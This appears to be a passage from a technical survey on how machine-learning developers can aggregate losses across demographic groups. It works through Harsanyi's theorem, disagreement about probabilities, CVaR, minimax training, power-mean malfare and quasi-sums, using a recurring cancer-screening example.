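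4. In geometric terms, L is perpendicular to everything that is perpendicular to **1**, R_A, R_B and R_C. By a standard result in linear algebra, L must then be a combination of those lists, so L = w_A R_A + w_B R_B + w_C R_C + b**1**.

The theorem is not very informative when there are few models. With only M1, M2 and M3, no two different lotteries leave all three groups indifferent, so every L satisfies Pareto indifference. The condition rules out more choices of L when a developer is choosing among thousands of models.

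### Positive and unique weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A collective with L = −R_A always prefers what A likes least, yet it is indifferent whenever A is.

If the collective only has to follow strict preferences that every group shares, it may give some groups a weight of zero. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a general version of this result, which guarantees only that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Strict Pareto is a stronger condition that requires the collective to prefer a model that is better for at least one group and worse for none. Mongin and Pivato note that the weights can then all be positive.

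The weights may also not be unique. Fleurbaey and colleagues give a condition that makes them unique apart from a common factor. For each group, there must be two lotteries between which only that group has a preference. The difference in L between those lotteries is then the group's weight multiplied by the difference in its own loss, so only one weight is possible. Strict Pareto makes that weight positive.

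Three models are too few to meet this condition for three groups. In the running example, 5R_A − 4R_B + 3R_C equals 24 for every model. Adding a fifth of this expression to the equal-weight sum changes the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 0.2, 1.6) and raises every model's total by 4.8. Both sets of weights therefore give the same ranking of all models and lotteries, even though the second gives A ten times the weight of B, so nobody could tell from the collective's choices which set it was using.

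### Where the weights come from

A collective that minimises 1,000R_A + R_B + R_C satisfies every condition of the theorem, including strict Pareto. The theorem therefore supports adding losses but does not justify treating groups equally. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi at first accepted that each observer would have their own weights. He later proposed choosing the units of the individual utilities so that all the weights were equal, but no assumption in the theorem justifies this.

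Peitler and Schlag add axioms to Harsanyi's to determine the weights, which leads them to scale each group's losses to run from 0 to 1. Nebel describes a different answer from the philosopher John Broome, who argues that the theorem's conclusion itself determines how to compare people. On this view, when we decide whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also deciding which benefit is larger. A developer who would raise A's loss by 2 to lower C's by 1 has therefore judged a unit of C's loss to be at least twice as bad as a unit of A's. The view explains what a weight means, but it also makes it hard to accuse a developer of giving A too little weight, because the developer can always reply that A's losses are small.

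The table compares three ways to set the weights when A, B and C make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the population. In the last row, a unit of loss is three times as bad for a member of A as for anybody else.

| Basis for the weights | Weights A : B : C | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every group | 1 : 1 : 1 | **12** | 18 | 13 |
| Group size | 1 : 1 : 3 | 30 | 30 | **27** |
| Group size and stake | 3 : 1 : 3 | **32** | 42 | 33 |

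Equal weights make each member of A count three times as much as each member of C. Under equal weights, the best model also depends on how the groups are divided. If the developer splits C into two groups with identical losses, the totals become 21, 24 and 20, and M3 replaces M1 as the best model. Weights based on size don't have this problem, because the two parts of C together keep C's original weight. Equal weights make more sense if the groups are parties to an agreement, such as hospitals that jointly own the tool, than if they are categories an analyst chose.

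Weights based on stake give more influence to people who have more to lose, but they are needed only if the loss functions leave the stakes out. If a unit of loss already means the same amount of harm in every group, weighting by stake counts the stakes twice.

### Whether the numbers measure harm

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem is not about utilitarianism, because utilitarianism adds up people's welfare, while the theorem adds up numbers derived from their choices between lotteries. Suppose that C is indifferent between a certain loss of 5 and a coin toss between losses of 1 and 9. C may be indifferent because the actual harm from a loss of 5 is halfway between the harms from the other two, or because C is unusually willing to gamble.

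If the actual harm to C is the square of its loss, for example, the certain option does 25 units of harm and the coin toss does 41 on average, but C still accepts the gamble. If harm is also the square of the loss for A and B, M3 does less total harm than M1, although M1 has the smaller sum of losses. Weymark added that the sum depends partly on notation, since anyone who describes the groups by their harm would write the same collective ranking as a sum of square roots.

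The lotteries also make the sum linear. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares Harsanyi's theorem with a related result based on the work of the economist Gérard Debreu, which allows an increasing function of unspecified shape. Harsanyi's assumptions require that function to be a straight line. If choices between lotteries are a poor guide to harm, the reason for choosing a straight line is weak.

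Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply with a further theorem. They imagine a utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the utilitarian also minimises a weighted sum of the losses revealed by people's choices. When welfare can vary widely enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's revealed loss is a straight-line function of their welfare. Anybody else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights.

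The reply assumes that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended in this way. Suppose again that harm is the square of the loss, and that two groups can have losses of (5, 5), (1, 7) or (7, 1). The total harm is 50 in all three cases. A coin toss between the last two gives each group an expected loss of 4, so both prefer it to (5, 5). A utilitarian who minimises expected harm is indifferent between the coin toss and (5, 5), and so can't respect the groups' shared preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem therefore works as a reply to Sen only if the collective should defer to people's willingness to gamble.

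In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. She suggests that before decision theory, terms such as "well-being" didn't refer to any one precise scale, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Defining well-being through choices between lotteries is then a legitimate way to make the term precise. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established only weighted utilitarianism.

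Her argument works well for the screening tool's cost ratios, which describe choices under uncertainty, such as the lowest risk of cancer at which a man would choose a biopsy. Usually nobody has another measure of how bad the errors are for him. Sen's objection is stronger if the developer has another measure, such as years of life lost, and it differs from the numbers inferred from patients' choices.

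### Which models a weighted sum can reach

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model is better for one group without being worse for another. Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because a model that was better for one group and worse for none would have a smaller sum.

Some Pareto-optimal models don't minimize any weighted sum of the groups' losses. Suppose three models give groups A and B losses of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). All three are Pareto-optimal, and the third is the minimax choice. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. One of the first two is always 5 or less, so the third model never has the smallest weighted sum.

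This happens because the set of available loss vectors isn't convex. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, and here the midpoint (5, 5) is missing. Allowing randomised models would add the missing points. A coin toss between the first two models gives both groups an expected loss of 5, so both would prefer it to (6, 6). Under Harsanyi's assumptions, then, minimising a weighted sum correctly rules out the third model. But if the developer can't randomise, or if a single toss would leave one group with a loss of 10 for years, the third model may be the best compromise, even though no choice of weights would select it.

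Some kinds of training, such as linear regression with squared error, avoid the problem. In linear regression, a model whose parameters are halfway between those of two others has a loss for each group no higher than the average of their losses. Every Pareto-optimal model therefore minimises some weighted sum, although one of the weights may be zero. For the two hospitals with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)² + 9, if the first has weight w, the best value is θ = 3 − 2w, which goes from 1 to 3 as w falls from 1 to 0. The minimax choice of θ = 3 corresponds to w = 0. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

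A compromise can be optimal under a weighted sum without being the only optimum. If the developer can randomise between (0, 10) and (10, 0) with any probabilities, equal weights make all the lotteries tie, and any other weights select one of the two extremes, so no weights make (5, 5) the only optimum.

Some priorities don't correspond to any weighted sum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. This result implies that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function can express a strict order of priority, such as serving A as well as possible and considering B only to break ties.

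### When groups disagree about probabilities

So far, the groups have disagreed about losses but accepted the same probabilities. Suppose now that there are two states of the world, and that A gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, B gives them r₁ and r₂, and the collective gives them q₁ and q₂, all above zero. A model leads to consequence x₁ in the first state and x₂ in the second. If A, B and the collective all minimise expected loss and Pareto indifference holds, the collective's expected loss must again be a weighted sum:

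q₁ℓ(x₁) + q₂ℓ(x₂) = w_A[p₁ℓ_A(x₁) + p₂ℓ_A(x₂)] + w_B[r₁ℓ_B(x₁) + r₂ℓ_B(x₂)] + b,

where ℓ, ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the losses that the collective, A and B assign to consequences.

Changing x₁ while x₂ stays the same shows that ℓ must mix ℓ_A and ℓ_B in the ratio w_A p₁ : w_B r₁. Changing x₂ instead shows that the ratio must be w_A p₂ : w_B r₂. Unless one group's loss function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's, the two ratios must be equal. If both weights are positive, then p₁/r₁ = p₂/r₂, and since each pair of probabilities adds to 1, A and B must have identical beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the collective has to ignore one of the groups.

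Philippe Mongin proved a result of this kind for Savage's theory in 1995. The conflict arises only when the groups differ in both their probabilities and their loss functions. If they have the same probabilities, the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum of losses. If they have the same loss function, the collective's probabilities are a weighted average of the groups' probabilities, which is called linear pooling.

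Relaxing the theory of rational choice does little to avoid the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains even if the sure-thing principle is replaced by the much weaker requirement to prefer an act that has a better consequence in every state. Another approach gives each group a set of plausible probability distributions, and the group ranks one model above another only if the first is better under every distribution in the set. The collective can then give every group a positive weight only if all the sets share at least one distribution.

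Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility and finds that the groups must share a distribution that each considers most plausible. If A's single best estimate of a disease's prevalence is 30% and B's is 31%, the collective still has to ignore one of them, even if both consider anything from 25% to 35% quite plausible. An ideal that fails because of a one-point difference probably has the wrong requirements, and most recent work identifies the Pareto condition as the problem.

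### Spurious unanimity

People can agree on a choice for opposed reasons, as when two men both want a duel because each expects to win. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) follows Mongin in calling such agreement spurious.

The same can happen with the screening tool. Group A's threshold is 0.1 and group C's is 0.8. Suppose A gives a patient a 15% chance of being ill, while C, which trusts a different test, gives the same patient a 90% chance. Both want the tool to flag the patient. A thinks illness is unlikely but is very worried about missing it, while C dislikes false alarms but is almost sure the patient is ill.

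If the developer averages the two probabilities, the result is 52.5%. If the developer also adds the losses, with a missed case counting as 1 for each group, a false alarm costs 1/9 + 4, or about 4.11, and a missed case costs 2. The combined threshold is then 4.11/6.11, or about 0.67. Since 52.5% is below this threshold, the tool doesn't flag the patient, although both groups wanted it to. This violates the Pareto condition, but it isn't obviously a mistake, because C would no longer want to flag the patient if the two groups came to agree on any probability between 10% and 80%.

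Contradictory beliefs can also be a reason for caution. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes experts who all expect the same value from a risky option, although some are certain of one event and others of an incompatible one. Since they can't all be right, a decision-maker may reasonably doubt them all and choose a safe option that each of them considers worse.

Spurious agreement can arise even when people have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think that the probability of some state is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform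 has positive expected utility for Ann if the probability is 0.8 and for Bob if it is 0.2. Yet the reform lowers their total utility by 40 whatever happens. If the collective also had to avoid judging the status quo at least as good, it could not add up their utilities with equal weights.

### Restricting the Pareto condition

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known fix in 2004. They apply the Pareto condition only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The collective loss from each consequence is then a weighted sum of the individual losses, and the collective probabilities are a weighted average of the individual ones.

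Mongin and Pivato give a counterexample that can be put in terms of data. Suppose a model's errors have three possible explanations, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A's data rule out the third explanation and B's data rule out the first. One repair works under the first and third explanations, and another works only under the second. Each group gives the first repair a 96% chance of working, so even the restricted condition requires the collective to choose it. But the two sets of data together leave only the second explanation, under which the first repair does not work. Averaging the groups' probabilities also fails, because it gives the correct explanation a probability of only 4%.

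Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, conclude that one theorem shouldn't settle both the weights, which are an ethical matter, and the probabilities, which are a factual one. They derive the weighted sum using events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, people may disagree about a quantity between 0 and 1, but nearly all of them will give its hundredth decimal digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. A Pareto condition applied only to choices that depend on such events makes the collective loss a weighted sum without constraining the collective's beliefs.

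A second condition covers beliefs. It applies to choices with only two possible outcomes, where everybody ranks those outcomes in the same way. If each person has a single probability distribution, this condition means the collective's distribution must be a weighted average of the individual ones. A developer who finds averaging unsuitable can drop this condition and keep the first.

Kurata and Nakamura's 2025 repair also applies only where people agree about the outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob would both get 30 from the reform in one state and −70 in the other, so it is worth having only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An earlier condition would still let the collective use a probability of 0.8, the highest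 figure in either range, and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by requiring that, for every pair of probabilities Ann and Bob might hold, the collective also consider some weighted average of the two.

The alternative is to keep the full Pareto condition and give up stable weights and a single set of beliefs for the collective. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that an AI agent making a series of decisions for people with different beliefs must then change their relative priority according to how well each of them predicted what the agent observes. If A and B start with equal weights and the agent observes something to which A gave a probability of 80% and B gave 20%, A's losses then count four times as much as B's. Both can accept this in advance because each expects to predict better than the other. The rule seems poor for patients, because making a bad forecast doesn't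 make their suffering matter less.

### Disputed labels and data

Groups that dispute the labels in a data set, such as which past patients really had cancer, disagree about probabilities. If a developer trains on one set of labels, every group's loss is calculated with the same probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem can apply. Choosing one set of labels overrules some groups' beliefs, but this is easier to justify than overruling their preferences because follow-up tests can show whose beliefs were right. If each group instead reports its own risk from its own labels, the sum mixes incompatible beliefs, and a model may look better for everyone only because of spurious unanimity. When the groups hold different data, the example of the three explanations suggests combining their data and not just their conclusions.

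A developer can't always tell which kind of disagreement they are dealing with. Mongin and Pivato cite an argument by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that a consequence in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. A missed cancer is an example, because some cancers would never have caused symptoms. Suppose that A and B both think that missing a dangerous cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that missing a harmless one does no harm. A believes that all the cancers the tool could find are dangerous, and B believes that only one in nine is. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss from a missed cancer is then 9 for A and 9 × 1/9 = 1 for B. These are the same ratios, 1:9 and 1:1, that gave the two groups their thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

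In that case A and B have the same values, and evidence about untreated cancers could resolve their disagreement entirely. Adding their losses with equal weights would give a threshold of 2/12, or about 0.17, but this treats a factual question as a difference in preferences.

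## Aggregators that give more weight to badly served groups

In a weighted sum, lowering C's loss from 9 to 8 counts as much as lowering it from 2 to 1. Many developers would want the first change to count for more, because C starts out worse off. Harsanyi's assumptions don't allow this, so a developer who wants it has to reject at least one of them. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed suitable aggregators from finance and welfare economics, and have developed others for online learning. Each family of aggregators can range from the plain mean or sum to something very close to the minimax rule.

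### Seven axioms from finance

In finance, a risk measure turns the possible losses of an investment into a single number. Williamson and Menon apply the same mathematics to group risks. They consider a model perfectly fair when every group has the same average loss, and propose seven axioms for an aggregator that promotes this equality. In the table, the score is the number the aggregator assigns to a loss vector.

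| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | A mixture of two loss vectors scores no more than the same mixture of their scores | Splitting the population into parts should not make the measured risk smaller |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the score | A change of unit should not change which model is best |
| Monotonicity | If no group's risk rises, the score doesn't rise | Reducing every group's risk should not count as a deterioration |
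| Lower semicontinuity | The loss vectors that score at most C form a closed set, for any C | This avoids technical problems with limits |
| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to every loss adds it to the score | The change leaves any unfairness as it was |
| Aversity | The score is above the mean unless all group risks are equal | Departures from perfect fairness need a penalty |
| Law invariance | The score depends on how common each level of risk is, not on which group has it | The names of the groups should not matter |

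The median is not convex, so splitting a loss vector into parts can lower the measured risk. M1's loss vector (1, 2, 9) is the sum of (1, 2, 0), the losses for A and B, and (0, 0, 9), the loss for C. The median of the whole is 2, but the medians of the parts are 1 and 0, so a developer could halve the measured risk by assessing the parts separately and adding the results. Convexity and positive homogeneity together prevent this. Convexity also makes the best model much easier to find when each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, because the score of any convex and monotonic aggregator is then convex in those parameters too.

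Williamson and Menon consider positive homogeneity desirable but not essential. Together with translation invariance, it means that the developer would choose the same model after multiplying all the losses by the same positive number and adding the same constant. The axioms therefore assume that both levels and differences of loss are comparable across groups. Aversity excludes the plain mean, which appears only as a limiting case.

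By a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev, every aggregator that satisfies the axioms has the form

score = mean + deviation,

where the deviation is zero if all the group risks are equal and positive otherwise. The theorem also limits the size of this penalty. Monotonicity holds only if the deviation never exceeds the gap between the largest group risk and the mean, so the score always lies between the mean and the largest risk.

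An aggregator that heavily penalizes differences between groups can violate monotonicity by giving a lower, and so better, score when every group's loss rises. The mean plus the standard deviation can do this. Three equally sized groups with losses (0, 3, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, for a score of about 3.41, while losses of (3.2, 3.2, 3.2) score only 3.2. Williamson and Menon give this aggregator as an example that fails convexity, but it is convex.

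### Conditional value at risk

Williamson and Menon's main example is CVaR, which averages the group risks over the worst-off 1 − α share of the groups. If the developer weights groups by size, this becomes a share of the population. At α = 0 the average covers everybody and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 1, only the worst-off group remains and CVaR becomes the largest group risk. For three groups with equal weights, the scores are:

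| α | Groups in the average | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | **4.00** | 6.00 | 4.33 |
| 1/3 | The worst-off two | 5.50 | 6.00 | **5.00** |
| 1/2 | The worst-off one and half of the next | 6.67 | 6.00 | **5.67** |
| 2/3 or more | The worst-off one | 9.00 | **6.00** | 7.00 |

M1 is best for α below 1/6, M3 between 1/6 and 5/9, and M2 above that. If A, B and C make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the population and are weighted by size, M3 is best up to α = 0.2, M2 is best above that, and M1 is never best.

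To train a model with CVaR, a developer doesn't need to sort the groups at every step. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that

CVaR = min over ρ of { ρ + [1/(1 − α)] × average of max(R_g − ρ, 0) }.

Groups with a risk below the cut-off ρ contribute nothing. Raising ρ slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but reduces the excess of every group above the cut-off. This lowers the total as long as more than a 1 − α share of the groups is above ρ. At the cut-off that minimises the total, the formula gives ρ plus the average excess of the worst-off 1 − α share, which is that share's average risk. For M1 with α = 1/3 and a cut-off of 2, only C is above the cut-off, by 7. The excess averaged over all three groups is 7/3, so the formula gives 2 + 3/2 × 7/3 = 5.5, as in the table. In training, the developer minimises over the model and ρ at the same time.

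Williamson and Menon also give a version for groups of equal weight, which averages the k largest of n risks, where k is nα rounded up. This contradicts their own limits for α, because it would select only the worst-off group when α is near 0 and all groups when α is near 1. The formula should use n(1 − α) instead of nα.

Their 2019 experiments used a synthetic dataset and Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy fell, and so did the gap between the groups' true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model identifies). The results were competitive with an existing fairness method. But the Adult experiment had only two groups, men and women, so it is weak evidence of how CVaR handles many groups. With two equally weighted groups, every α of 0.5 or more gives the minimax rule, and smaller values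 only mix the two risks in different proportions.

*MESD* (2026) uses CVaR to measure how much the stability of a model's explanations varies between intersectional groups, such as Black women. Many of these groups have few members, which makes their estimates noisy, so the method adjusts for the noise before aggregating the estimates.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) builds on Williamson and Menon's approach. Its main aggregator is the mean plus a penalty for groups whose risk is above the mean. In its simplest form, the penalty is the average amount by which group risks exceed the mean, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 1, M1 scores 4 + 5/3 = 5.67, M2 scores 6 and M3 scores 5.22, so M3 is best. Dentcheva and Tian apply this kind of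 aggregator first across groups with the same true outcome, and then across outcomes.

In 100 runs on the Adult dataset, the lowest true positive rate of any racial group averaged 74% of the highest with an ordinary linear classifier and 88% with this method. The F1 score, a summary of how well a classifier identifies positives, rose slightly from 0.781 to 0.789. When the groups were men and women, the method was no fairer than an older one that limits the correlation between predictions and group membership.

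In a second test, they trained on data from California to predict who has public health insurance, and applied the results to eight states. The ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate among five racial groups rose from 0.75 to 0.82. The F1 score improved in five states but fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas (in Texas, from 0.675 to 0.639). The fairness benefit carried over to states with different populations better than the accuracy benefit. The ratio can also rise because the best-served group is served less well, so a higher ratio doesn't by itself show that the worst-served group gained.

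Other researchers minimise the largest group loss, or include it in the objective. (In statistics, minimax often refers to unknown data instead of groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, for instance, looks for the estimation rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss for a planner who has already decided how much each group counts.) Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, add the rule to gradient boosting, a method that builds a model from many small decision trees. Each round has three steps:

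1. Calculate each group's loss under the current model.
2. Shift weight towards the group with the largest loss.
3. Add a small tree that reduces the weighted loss.

One variant of boosting minimises (1 − λ) times the overall average loss plus λ times the largest group loss. In an illustration with Brazilian exam data and eight groups defined by race and gender, the worst-off group's true positive rate on the training data reached nearly 0.75 with λ = 0.5, but never passed 0.5 with ordinary boosting. Training took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary boosting, compared with 11 to 42 times as long for two earlier minimax methods.

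Pereira and colleagues also report failures. On small datasets, values of λ close to 1 could hurt training, because each round then learned only from the worst-off group, which often had few members. In a regression task, putting more weight on the worst-off group when selecting the model increased that group's error on new data. They suggest that the models generalised poorly for a small group. When models were selected by true positive rate, putting enough weight on the worst-off group's rate led to the selection of models that predict a positive result for everybody on three of the four datasets, because such models have a true positive rate of 100% in every group.

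Several other results are more favourable:

- In *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing strokes, the gap between groups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 passes through the training data. The loss of the worst-off group fell too, so the smaller gap was not just the result of serving other groups less well.
- *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines worst-group training with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals' data. The method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the alternatives without lowering overall accuracy.
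- *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares training methods on six measures of unfairness, such as differences in true positive rates. Minimax training did better on all six than sampling the data uniformly or fitting the model to one group.
- For models that generate images of faces, *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) reports that minimax training narrowed the differences in loss between groups, though by how much depended on the type of model.

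These results make it likely that such training can help the worst-off group when there is enough data about it. The evidence is weaker for small groups, which are often the ones developers worry about most.

### Malfare and power means

Cyrus Cousins starts from welfare economics in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. He defines malfare as a measure of a population's overall harm, and adapts the usual axioms for measuring welfare to losses:

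- Strict monotonicity: malfare rises if any group's loss rises and no other group's falls.
- Weighted symmetry: only the total weight at each level of loss matters, so splitting a group into two parts with the same loss changes nothing.
- Continuity: small changes in losses or weights don't make malfare jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: if a group has the same loss under two models, the size of that loss doesn't affect how they rank.
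- Independence of common scale: multiplying all the losses by the same number doesn't change the ranking.
- Multiplicative linearity, a stronger version of the previous axiom: doubling every loss doubles malfare.
- Unit scale: if every group has a loss of 1, malfare is 1.
- A transfer principle: if every group's loss moves closer to the mean, or no further from it, and the mean stays the same, malfare doesn't rise.

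Only one family satisfies all of these axioms, the power means

M_p = (Σ w_g R_g^p)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1,

where the weights w_g add up to 1. Independence of unconcerned agents and continuity make it possible to rank models by a sum with a separate term for each group. Symmetry requires the same function of loss in every term, apart from the weights. Independence of common scale requires that function to have the same shape at every scale, which leaves only powers and the logarithm. The next two axioms settle how to convert the sum back into a loss, and the transfer principle excludes any p below 1.

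The screening models have these power means when the groups have equal weights:

| p | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.00** | 6.00 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5.35 | 6.00 | **4.73** |
| 10 | 8.06 | **6.00** | 6.27 |

The parameter p of the power mean sets how much priority a badly served group gets. A small reduction in a loss of 9 counts 3^(p − 1) times as much as the same reduction in a loss of 3. This factor is 1 when p = 1, 3 when p = 2 and 19,683 when p = 10. M1 is best up to about p = 1.3, M3 from there to about 7.1, and M2 above that. As p grows without limit, the power mean approaches the largest loss, which is the quantity the minimax rule minimizes. The minimax rule fails strict monotonicity, because it ignores an increase in any smaller loss that doesn't rise above the largest.

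Minimising malfare is usually not the same as maximising a similar measure of benefits. Suppose that two equal groups have error rates of 0 and 0.9 under one model, and both have 0.66 under another. The power mean of the errors with p = 2 is about 0.64 for the first model and 0.66 for the second, so the first is better. The accuracies are 1 and 0.1 under the first model, and 0.34 for both groups under the second. Their geometric mean, a standard measure of welfare, is about 0.32 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, so by this measure the second is better. The ranking depends heavily on where the zero of the scale is. Cousins prefers to work with losses directly because machine learning usually provides losses, and there is no neutral way to convert them into benefits.

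Cousins proves that for any p of 1 or more, the error in malfare is never larger than the largest error in the estimated group risks. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the group's true risk, the estimated malfare is within 0.01 of the true malfare. But estimates for small groups are often poor, and a large p makes malfare depend on them.

An experiment on the Adult dataset used five racial groups, including white people (85% of the data), Black people (10%) and Native Americans (1%). As p rose from 1 to 32, training loss generally increased for white and Asian people and fell for the other groups. It fell most for Black people at first, and at larger values of p it fell sharply for Native Americans. The gap between training and test results also widened, especially in groups with only about 400 members. Raising p to protect a small group may therefore overfit the model to that group's few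 hundred records.

### Quasi-sums

Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, study a different setting. A learner makes a prediction in each of many rounds after seeing the advice of several experts, and the aggregator combines the losses from all the rounds. They assume four axioms:

- Continuity.
- Monotonicity: a larger loss in any round makes the total larger.
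- Associativity: combining some of the losses first, and then combining the results, gives the same total as combining them all at once.
- Loss compatibility: losses of 0 add up to 0.

Every aggregator that satisfies these axioms is a quasi-sum,

u⁻¹(u(x₁) + … + u(x_n)),

where u is a continuous, strictly increasing function with u(0) = 0. Each loss goes through u, the results are added, and the inverse function turns the sum back into a loss. With u(x) = x this is the ordinary sum. If doubling every loss must also double the total, u has to be a power of x, and the quasi-sum then ranks models in the same way as a power mean with equal weights.

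The proof relies on a 1948 theorem by the mathematician János Aczél. He showed that any continuous, strictly increasing and associative way of combining two numbers amounts to applying a function u to each, adding the results, and applying the inverse of u to the sum. This gives the formula for two losses. Since two losses of 0 combine to 0, u(0) = u(0) + u(0), so u(0) must be 0. Associativity allows losses to be combined two at a time, so bringing in one loss at a time extends the formula to any number of losses.

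Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call associativity the most contested of the axioms and acknowledge that their result depends mainly on it. A learner who cares more about recent rounds than old ones violates it. The plain mean also violates it, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, and the mean of 1.5 and 9 is 5.25, whereas the mean of all three numbers is 4. The sum of the two largest losses violates it too. This sum is 11 for M1, but if the developer first combines 2 and 9 into 11 and then adds 1, the result is 12.

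The shape of u determines whether large losses get extra weight, and the axioms don't require that they do. When the loss is already large, an extra unit of loss counts for more if u is convex, such as x², and for less if u is concave, such as √x.

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues tested several aggregation functions by combining the forecasts of nine simple classifiers, which used daily records from four German weather stations to label days as sunny, cloudy, unsettled or rainy/snowy. With √x or the plain sum, many forecasts had almost no loss but some had very large ones. With x², large losses were rarer but many forecasts were slightly worse. The effect was even stronger with x¹⁰. They describe the study as exploratory and point out that the results can't show which function is better, because each one defines a different goal.

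Using quasi-sums for groups means replacing each round's loss with a group's risk, which requires further assumptions. The developer must measure every group's losses in the same unit and from the same zero. The developer must also accept associativity, which means that groups A and B can always be combined into one number before C is added. A quasi-sum also has no weights, so splitting C into two groups with the same risk would count its loss twice. Cousins's weighted symmetry prevents this double counting.

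In online learning, a convex u expresses one forecaster's dislike of large losses. When the losses belong to different groups, choosing a convex u is instead a moral judgement about whose losses matter more, and the forecaster's preferences don't justify that judgement.

Applying u to a group's average loss is different from applying it to each member's loss. A group in which everybody has a loss of 5 and a group split evenly between losses of 0 and 10 both have an average of 5. With u(x) = x², both groups contribute 25 if the developer squares the group average. If the developer squares each person's loss before averaging, the first group contributes 25 and the second contributes 50. Aggregators of group risks are therefore unaffected by inequality within groups.

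### Whether unaffected groups should matter

The two earlier models, with losses (2, 5, z) and (4, 4, z), give group C the same loss. If the developer minimises the average loss of the two worst-off groups, the better model depends on z. When z = 0, the averages are 3.5 and 4, so the first model is better. When z = 9, they are 7 and 6.5, so the second is better. The ranking changes at z = 3. Under a power mean, the ranking never depends on z. With p = 2, the first model is better for every z, because 4 + 25 is less than 16 + 16. With p = 3, the second is better for every z, because 8 + 125 is more than 64 + 64.

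Aggregators that satisfy Cousins's independence of unconcerned agents, the group version of the sure-thing principle, are called separable.

| Aggregator | Separable | Choice unchanged by adding a constant to all losses | Choice unchanged by multiplying all losses by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR with α between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax | No | Yes | Yes |
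| Power mean with finite p above 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quasi-sum with u(x) = eˣ − 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the conditions of Deschamps and Gevers's theorem, only the sum and minimax with tie-breaking have all three properties, so any compromise between the two must lack at least one. CVaR is not separable, and the ranking given by a power mean can depend on where the zero of the loss scale is set.

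The argument for separability is that the choice between the models doesn't affect C. A and B gain and lose the same amounts whether z is 0 or 9, so it is hard to explain to B why its claim succeeds only when C is doing badly. Without separability, the developer also needs an accurate estimate of C's loss to make the choice. If a new survey raised the estimate from 2.9 to 3.1, the choice would change.

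A defender of CVaR can answer that whether a group counts as badly served depends on how the other groups fare. When z = 0, A and B are the two worst-off groups, so both of their losses count. When z = 9, C is one of the two worst off, so only the larger of A's and B's losses still counts. This makes sense if the aim is to help a fixed share of the population, as when a health service has promised to improve care for its worst-served third.

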